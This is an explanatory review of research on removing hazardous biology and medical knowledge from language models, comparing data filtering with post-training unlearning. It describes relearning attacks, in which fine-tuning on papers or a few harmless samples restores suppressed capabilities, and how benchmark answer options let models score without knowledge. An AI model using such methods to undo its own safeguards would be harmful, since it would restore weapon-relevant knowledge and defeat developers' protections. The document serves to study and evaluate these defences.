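Experimenters can easily leave rules out of an artificial grammar because they wrote all of them. To build a reference model for a hazardous science, researchers must find the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents, remove it, and pretrain a language model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The computing contract for their pretraining runs was $476,000, which helps explain why such models are rare.

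### A proxy for hazardous knowledge

They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the benchmark on which Zephyr-7B lost and regained its score. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives the split as 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Experts wrote the biology questions about *dual-use* knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, in subjects such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. The questions are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous material. A high score shows that a model knows related facts, but not that it could help someone make a weapon, because that also takes practical skill.

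All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and worked questions. Models with filtered data trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach the same total. O'Brien and colleagues stopped there because the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the biology questions by then.

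They filtered the data with a blocklist of 6,178 specialised terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the hazardous topics. The *strong filter* removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the last. The *weak filter* worked the same way in the first stage. In the last stage, it ran a trained classifier on the documents with at least two terms and kept those classified as harmless, so it removed only 4.96%.

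For comparison, they suppressed the knowledge in the unfiltered model after training. One method was Circuit Breaking, which Siddiqui and colleagues had tried on image classifiers. The other combined Circuit Breaking with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model not to produce it under those perturbations. Before any relearning, the suppressed and filtered models had similar scores. Suppression worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering worked slightly better when the test didn't show the options.

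### Right answers without the question

The answer options in WMDP contain many clues to the correct answer. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

They therefore made two stricter subsets. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. For the second, they kept 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, so the model could not compare the options.

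| Model | All questions | The 405 removed questions | The 868 remaining questions | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Guessing would score 25% in every column. The filtered models scored about 25% without the answer options, so their higher scores on the 868 questions probably depended on comparing the options.

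The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the questions left out of the stricter subset, but by less than 9 on those kept. The unfiltered model must have answered many of the excluded questions from knowledge, because filtering out biology text shouldn't affect tricks such as choosing the longest answer. Someone who knows the subject can often tell, without seeing the question, that only one of four statements about a virus is true. Excluding such questions makes the test harder to game, but it probably also removes questions that a model could answer from general biology. A model may therefore be able to reconstruct a smaller share of the answers on the stricter subset than on the full benchmark.

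The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer biology questions in this format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues applied the blocklist to a set of multiple-choice documents, then trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on the nearly 99,000 that remained. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

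Another experiment shows that test scores can rise without any new knowledge. The researchers added deliberately false biology documents to the last stage of a filtered model's training, hoping to make it more ignorant, but its scores often rose. They suspect that the biology-like text made the model better at exploiting patterns in the questions. This is a problem for the whole field because tests of capability removal have mostly been multiple-choice, according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025).

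### Relearning from the same papers

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on scientific papers about the hazardous topics. The suppressed models lost their protection early, while the filtered models kept theirs for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long.

The relearning data included papers that the experts had used to write test questions, so an information budget, which counts bits, could not show that the answers came from outside that data. But the filtered models were trained on the same papers, so any answers in the text and any benefit from practice were available to them too.

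This counts against the idea that general knowledge of biology is enough for fast relearning. The filtered models had kept more than 90% of the training documents and averaged within two points of the unfiltered model on MMLU. They also began relearning at about the same level as the suppressed models. If general knowledge were enough to work out the hazardous material quickly from relevant papers, the filtered models should have done so. The suppressed models' advantage suggests that they had kept something from their original training on that material.

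A small amount of harmless training has restored most of a suppressed model's score. Training on general text unrelated to biology did not change the filtered models' scores, so in this case the excess recovery equals the suppressed model's entire gain.

The suppressed models also differed from the filtered ones in having been through Circuit Breaking, so O'Brien and colleagues applied it to filtered models as well. These models resisted relearning at least as well as those with filtering alone. Circuit Breaking itself therefore doesn't make a model quick to relearn, and the difference between the groups came from their pretraining data.

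### What else the blocklist removed

But the filtered models had also missed text that wasn't hazardous. To train their classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3, judge about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had caught. It classed only 11% of them as hazardous, even though they had instructed it to flag borderline cases. If that sample is typical, about nine-tenths of the web documents that the strong filter removed were not hazardous.

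Much of the removed material was probably ordinary biology and medicine. A random sample of the blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. The filter removed any document containing at least two such terms, so it must have removed many harmless papers on immunology or cell biology. The terms also came from the same collection of papers as the relearning data. A filtered model therefore had to learn much of the papers' vocabulary during relearning, whereas a suppressed model had already learned it.

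The filtered models had no residue of the hazardous material, and they also lacked some of the adjacent knowledge from which they could have rebuilt it. Either or both could explain why they relearned slowly. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, so it may make residue look more important than it is.

The general-knowledge scores don't show whether filtering also removed related biology. The strong filter lowered MMLU from 44.9% to 43.2%, and the weak filter left it at 44.8%. But most of MMLU's 57 subjects have nothing to do with biology or medicine. If a model lost 10 points in each of eight subjects that do, such as virology and anatomy, the overall average would fall by only 1.4 points. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology separately, and describe the effects of filtering on general capabilities as minor. This is some evidence that the related biology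 survived, but a model could do well on those tests and still lack the specialised cell biology and immunology that would help it most with virology.

The researchers also gave the models questions along with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so they could clearly still read technical biology. However, the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer using the passage, so success didn't require much background knowledge.

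The strongly and weakly filtered models trained on the same filtered text for the first 500 billion tokens, so comparing them is less informative than the filters' names suggest. In the last stage, the weakly filtered model trained on blocked documents that the classifier had approved, in place of the ones removed. It still resisted relearning despite this extra exposure to neighbouring biology, which is modest evidence that a lack of such material wasn't the main cause of the resistance.

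Other versions of the filter would make a better comparison. One model was trained with the classifier applied in both stages, and before relearning it scored about as low as the strongly filtered model, with 35.3% on the 868 questions and 25.7% without the options. An even narrower filter, used for another model, removed only 0.94% of the first-stage documents, about a ninth as many as the blocklist alone. If that model also relearned slowly, missing general biology would be an unlikely explanation, though some hazardous text may have got past such a narrow filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of design for models of protein sequences, with several levels of filtering and a measurement of how much computation it takes to recover the lost capability.

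The confound also matters to researchers who use these models as a standard for unlearning. *RA²* (2026) uses a filtered model as its reference and assumes that model will stay close to the unfiltered one on harmless questions near the forget set. This is reasonable for a precise filter but less so for the blocklist.

### Removing the neighbouring fields on purpose

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested the effect of missing adjacent knowledge more directly. They trained 254-million-parameter models on the English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology in general, rather than hazardous material. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

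They also developed a method called *selective gradient masking*, which trains on the unwanted material but confines what the model learns from it to a few chosen weights. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only these weights. They switched the biology weights off while training on some of the other articles, so that the model wouldn't come to depend on those weights. After training, they set the biology weights to zero.

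They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. To measure the damage to performance in neighbouring fields, they calculated how much less training an unfiltered model would need to perform equally well in them.

| Model | Biology tokens needed to catch up | Training equivalent lost in neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|
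| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million | – |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 7% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 38% |

The strict filter removed most of the model's knowledge of neighbouring fields but increased the biology text needed for relearning by only 8% compared with the weak filter. That difference is 25 training steps, or about 6.5 million biology tokens, and is the smallest the figures can show because all the step counts are multiples of 25. The model unlearned with RMU needed less than a sixth as much biology text as the weakly filtered model. Both models had been trained on text about medicine and chemistry, but only the RMU model had also been trained on the biology articles.

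The masked model had processed the biology articles during training. Once the researchers deleted the weights that learned from them, it relearned no faster than the strictly filtered model, even though it knew more medicine and chemistry. This suggests that fast relearning depends on the weights in which the original training stored the material. However, masking had also slightly weakened the model in general, which could slow any learning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that was equally weak overall, the two learned at similar rates in the later stages of retraining.

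These results make the confound in *Deep Ignorance* less worrying, but they don't remove it. The other articles in the retraining mixture may have taught the strictly filtered model some medicine and chemistry. Wikipedia's biology section also contains many articles on single species, and chemistry can't tell a reader where a particular beetle lives. Neighbouring fields might help much more with a laboratory method or an explanation of how a virus enters a cell. The models behind these results were also far smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

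### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a much smaller gap between filtering and suppression. They removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep biology, then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, a model trained with medical documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU. By this measure, a model with little medical training could learn medicine almost as fast as a suppressed model could relearn it.

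One reason may be that the filtered model had still learned a fair amount of medicine, because a filter that removes only whole documents leaves in the medical sentences found in ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford also trained a model on data from which they had removed individual medical words and phrases. It needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model and almost nine times as many as the model with document filtering. However, its training data also lacked much of medicine's vocabulary, so it may have needed some of the extra tokens to learn the words.

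Another likely reason is how recovery was measured. The unfiltered model used for comparison had received no extra training on medical papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written, including their headings, abbreviations and statistical phrases. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same measure, and its filtered model with about 1 billion parameters caught up after only 100,000 tokens. That much text, about the length of a novel, could hardly teach the medicine that the filter had removed. The Wikipedia models needed hundreds of times as much text, perhaps because they had already learned Wikipedia's style and had only the content left to learn.

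Glarou and Jaggi wanted to make a model even harder to retrain than a filtered one. They pretrained it on text without the medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary steps they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table compares this method with three others at the largest model size. The biology column shows how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers to biology questions.

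| Method | Damage to biology | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The model with suppression during pretraining needed 20 times as much text as the model with filtering alone to relearn medicine, though it had lost only a little more biology. The two models that had lost the most biology relearned medicine about 9 and 14 times faster than the model with suppression during pretraining. So in this experiment, missing adjacent knowledge doesn't explain which models were slow.

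Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained without the medical documents, and it then needed about one and a half times as much text to catch up. RMU can therefore delay relearning even when there is little to restore. A suppressed model that still has residue may face the same delay. Rathi and Radford compared such a model with a filtered model that had not been suppressed, so their comparison probably understates how much the residue helps.

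## Why the distinction is hard to draw for hazardous knowledge

The biology experiments used a filter to identify hazardous text, and a different filter would have produced a different reference model. Experiments on random birthdays avoid this problem because their forget set is a list of names and years. Nobody has such a list for hazardous knowledge, which makes it harder to build a reference model and to choose held-out items.

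### No agreed boundary

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to make croissants. One team trains a reference model without croissant recipes. Another team thinks the skill lies in folding butter into dough, so it also leaves out recipes for puff pastry and Danish pastries. During relearning, the unlearned model gains 60 points, the first team's reference model gains 50, and the second team's gains 20. The first team therefore reports an excess recovery of 10 points and the second reports 40, for the same unlearned model. The results differ because the first team treats knowledge of puff pastry as adjacent knowledge, while the second treats it as possible residue.

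*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty as a choice between removing too little and removing too much. To make an image generator forget Spider-Man, a developer could delete the copyrighted pictures, but photographs of people in Halloween costumes would remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than anyone wanted. The paper's safety example is high-school chemistry. Someone who knows it can derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want a model without that knowledge.

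O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of unacceptable behaviour tends to leave grey areas. They used performance on WMDP as their target and did not try to resolve those grey areas.

Biologists have a partial solution for proteins, because they can measure how closely two sequences are related. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* defines six nested sets of proteins to exclude. The widest contains all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, and the narrowest contains only influenza A proteins. Researchers can then test several boundaries instead of having to justify a single one. But they still have to decide how similar a protein must be to count as a close relative, and there is no equally natural measure of similarity for documents about laboratory work.

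### Skills and combinations

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a specific fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. Cooking dinner for eight is a capability that combines knowledge of recipes, how long each dish takes, and which dishes can share an oven. An experimenter can't divide this ability, or the ability to write code, into independent parts and hold out half of them.

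A capability could also be partly restored and partly rebuilt. For example, a model might recover the recipes from its weights but work out the timing afresh.

The protein study gives some evidence that how much a capability depends on the removed material varies from task to task. Its largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins when the researchers left all viral proteins out of its training. The loss was greater for measures of viral fitness than for measures of a protein's stability, perhaps because the model had learned more about stability from other proteins. On another task, predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other, precision fell by only 2.8 percentage points, so much of that ability evidently doesn't require viral examples.

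Whether a capability is dangerous also depends on the user. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who already has nearly everything needed for a harmful procedure and asks a model for one innocuous detail they are missing. A test of the model alone cannot measure how much the answer helps that person.

According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives expert-level guidance, beyond what public tools offer, that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon measures recall of hazardous knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, and also uses independent studies in which people work with the model. Researchers can easily repeat a multiple-choice test at every checkpoint of a relearning experiment, but they can hardly repeat a study with human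 participants that often. Most of the evidence on relearning is therefore about recall, although developers are concerned about practical help.

### Text that nobody can list

Even with an agreed boundary, a developer would have to find every document on the wrong side of it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could produce some basic French even though its developers had trained it on English documents. A few of those documents contained short French passages, such as a quoted sentence. If someone had used GPT-2 as a reference model that had "never learned French", it would have looked as if it had worked out its French from English.

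Bogen and colleagues give a similar example with images. The image generator CommonCanvas can draw Mickey Mouse, even though its developers trained it without copyrighted pictures of him. Some of the personal photographs in its training data included him.

Hazardous documents that the filter misses give the reference model a head start. Its gain during relearning is then too large and the excess recovery too small, which makes reconstruction look easier than it is. A filter that removes too much, as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* seems to have done, can make the residue look larger. A real filter for hazardous text probably makes both errors, and we can't tell which matters more without an independent count of each.

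One possible way around this is to use a training method that tolerates labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues' masking method confines unwanted knowledge to weights that developers can delete. When some of the labels were wrong, it removed more of that knowledge than filtering did. Less knowledge from the unwanted text leaked into the other weights in larger models. The method might eventually produce cleaner reference models, but developers would still have to use it from the start of pretraining.

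### Expensive models and secret tests

*Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey by Lizzo and Heck (2026), describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. A good comparison would also need several reference models, and the developer of a leading model can rarely afford to train even one more.

Testing a smaller model in place of a larger one can give the wrong answer. In the protein study, filtering out viral training data significantly reduced the ability to predict mutation effects only in models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. An experimenter who had stopped at 150 million would have concluded that the viral data hardly mattered for this task.

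Some developers now filter hazardous material out of their training data, so they already have something like a reference model. But they would also need a version trained on the unfiltered data, so that they could remove the hazardous knowledge by unlearning and then retrain the model on it. With only the filtered model, they can measure how fast it learns the material, but not how much faster an unlearned model relearns it.

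When a test is secret, it is harder for outsiders to check whether a model scored well because it has the knowledge or because the questions gave away the answers. Outsiders could discover that WMDP's answer options contain many clues because the benchmark is public. A more realistic secret test could have the same flaw without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

The training material is sensitive too. Researchers must apply for access to WMDP's collection of biology papers for unlearning, and O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release their filtered pretraining data. Withholding the data is reasonable, but it prevents others from counting how many harmless documents the filter caught. They released their models, so other groups can still repeat the relearning experiments.

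### Whether a return means that removal failed

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that removed knowledge can come back even after perfect unlearning. They divide knowledge into *axioms*, the smallest units, and *theorems*, which a model can build from axioms. In their example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer could erase the concept of a tiger completely, but the model would still need "cat", "big" and "striped" for other animals. If a user then describes a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again.

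They call this *ununlearning*. In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the removed material, and

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, the unlearned model gives about the same answers as the original. The paper concludes that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

The tiger example may make reconstruction look easier than it is in practice. The user already knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat, so the prompt supplies the definition that the developer had removed. The argument matters most when a user can give the model a short description and get back a lot they didn't know. *UnUnlearning* does not measure how often this happens with difficult material.

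Experiments support the part of the argument about prompts. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use biology from a passage in the prompt, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. But a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the argument can't explain why five harmless training samples restored most of Zephyr-7B's score. It shows that the return of knowledge doesn't always mean failed removal, but not that removal succeeded in any particular case.

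Bogen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating two goals, removing training data and suppressing outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Their examples support this in different ways:

- A model might produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It could do so only by a very lucky guess, so if the right number came back reliably, that would be good evidence that the model had stored it.
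- A model might infer a person's health from details in the prompt and from what it has learned about similar people. This is reconstruction, and deleting that person's records wouldn't prevent it.
- CommonCanvas can draw Mickey Mouse because some pictures of him stayed in the data. This is incomplete filtering, not inference.

A missing piece of hazardous knowledge is more like the inference about health when it follows from ordinary science, and more like the phone number when it is an arbitrary detail that someone found by trial and error. A real procedure may well include both kinds.

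When a model easily regains knowledge, other researchers take this as a sign that the knowledge was only hidden. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, separate three levels of unlearning: suppressing behaviour, weakening internal representations, and true forgetting, which makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They say that gradient ascent leaves the underlying representations largely intact. They think that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting and that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it.

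The experiments with matched reference models support this view well for current unlearning methods. But a relearning attack alone can't test for true forgetting as Shankar and colleagues define it, because the retrained model might also relearn quickly. And as with Wu and colleagues' invented families, a model could meet this standard and still retain enough knowledge to work out the hazardous material.

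Some researchers also make the reverse inference, that a model which resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the machinery for a harmful capability. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers that argue this, and hope such evidence could help developers show that a model is safe because it can't do harm. But slow relearning is only moderate evidence of inability, because suppression can also delay learning, as it did in Glarou and Jaggi's pretraining experiments.

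Barez and colleagues say that current methods typically mask capabilities and leave most of the neural patterns behind them untouched. They also say that a model could rebuild a capability by recombining harmless knowledge, for example by assembling a security exploit from basic programming concepts. These claims are compatible, because masking could explain today's fast recoveries while reconstruction limits what a perfect method could achieve. Many experiments support masking, but Barez and colleagues offer reconstruction of hazardous capabilities only as a possibility and don't describe a model that has done it.

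### What each explanation would change

A dangerous capability that returns after little training is a risk whether it was restored or learned afresh. But restoring a capability may require different data from learning it afresh. An ordinary customer might accidentally restore a suppressed capability by training on a few harmless samples, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* needed papers on the hazardous topics.

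Computation is a small obstacle in either case. The protein study estimates that a fine-tuning run as long as the longest in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50. Getting suitable data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that a good set of papers for relearning could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They add that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results.

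Removing residue achieves little when the necessary data are available. The protein study fine-tuned its filtered models on viral sequences and tested them on other viral sequences. The largest model, which had never been trained on a viral protein, caught up with the unfiltered one using $47 to $79 of computing time and less than half a percent as many tokens as pretraining. An unlearning method that left no residue would give no better protection than filtering did. The fine-tuning data taught the model about viral proteins, so the model didn't reconstruct the ability from retained knowledge alone.

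Restored and rebuilt capabilities therefore have different remedies. If a capability was restored, developers can try to remove more of it, or keep the model from learning it in the first place. If the model rebuilt it from other knowledge, they would have to remove some of that knowledge too. The strict filter of Shilov and colleagues did this, but it also greatly weakened the model in neighbouring sciences. Alternatively, developers could put safeguards outside the weights, such as screening prompts and answers or controlling who can fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge.

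Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and run it without the safeguards that sit outside those weights. Suppressing knowledge during pretraining, which Glarou and Jaggi tested on medicine, is another option for these models because it could slow an attacker under either explanation.

Removing knowledge can have its own risks. Barez and colleagues worry that a model which knows nothing about security vulnerabilities might fail to notice them, and that safety guardrails may depend on some of the knowledge developers want to remove. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, and models pretrained on data without medical words and phrases generalised better from this training than models pretrained on unfiltered data. This partly answers the concern, since a model may be able to recognise a forbidden subject without knowing much about it, but it doesn't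 show that such a model could spot a flaw in a piece of code.

### Whether better reasoning will make rebuilding easier

A model that reasons better should be able to derive more from the same facts. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 inferred unstated facts better than GPT-3.5 did, and Shumailov and colleagues assume that a model needs reasoning skill to use a new definition. Reconstruction therefore seems likely to become easier as models reason better, but the best recent evidence is mixed and concerns model size rather than reasoning.

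The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as they grow. Rathi and Radford also compared how much computation the two kinds of model need to predict medical text equally well. When they removed medical words and phrases from the training data of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match it with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had less effect on smaller models. If larger models could easily fill in the missing knowledge from related knowledge, the gap should have narrowed.

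However, the filtered models also improved with size. In the protein study, growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. The filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered models (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). Larger filtered models could infer more about viral proteins from other proteins, even though they fell further behind the unfiltered models.

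Larger protein models also needed more retraining. The researchers trained all the models on the same number of tokens, and the larger ones needed a larger fraction of that number to recover their language-modelling performance. Rathi and Radford reported a conflicting result for language models, so this pattern may not hold generally.

None of these models reasons at length before answering. No published experiment appears to have removed hazardous knowledge, or a harmless stand-in for it, from a leading reasoning model and compared what that model can work out with what a reference model can. Better reasoning could also matter most during use, when the model might derive the missing knowledge without retraining, and relearning curves wouldn't detect that.

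### What developers and safety institutes say

Most leading developers use some filtering of pretraining data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. But in the public statements that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed in 2025, no developer specified what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a more recent example, describes removing duplicates, sexually explicit and similar content, and sensitive personal data. It says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Its description of filtering doesn't mention hazardous science.

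Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. According to the protein study, filtering is the preferred safeguard for such models, but nobody had properly tested how well it resists retraining.

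Researchers inside the large companies have been sceptical of unlearning for some time. Nine Google DeepMind researchers wrote *UnUnlearning*. Bogen and colleagues, whose work included contributions from Google DeepMind and Microsoft staff, advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They don't expect unlearning to improve much soon, so they recommend judging developers by whether they made reasonable efforts to remove or suppress the material. Their advice, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, doesn't cover the later work on filtering.

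In 2024, an interim international report on AI safety, written for governments, said that unlearning could help remove some undesirable capabilities. Staff at the British government's AI Security Institute have since contributed to several more cautious papers, though these aren't official policy. Barez and colleagues, who also include a researcher at Singapore's institute, call unlearning one component of a broader safety framework and consider it better suited to deleting data than to controlling capabilities. *Deep Ignorance* calls filtering a promising layer of defence for open-weight models. The protein study is less optimistic, concluding that filtering is moderately effective at first but that its effect doesn't last against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.
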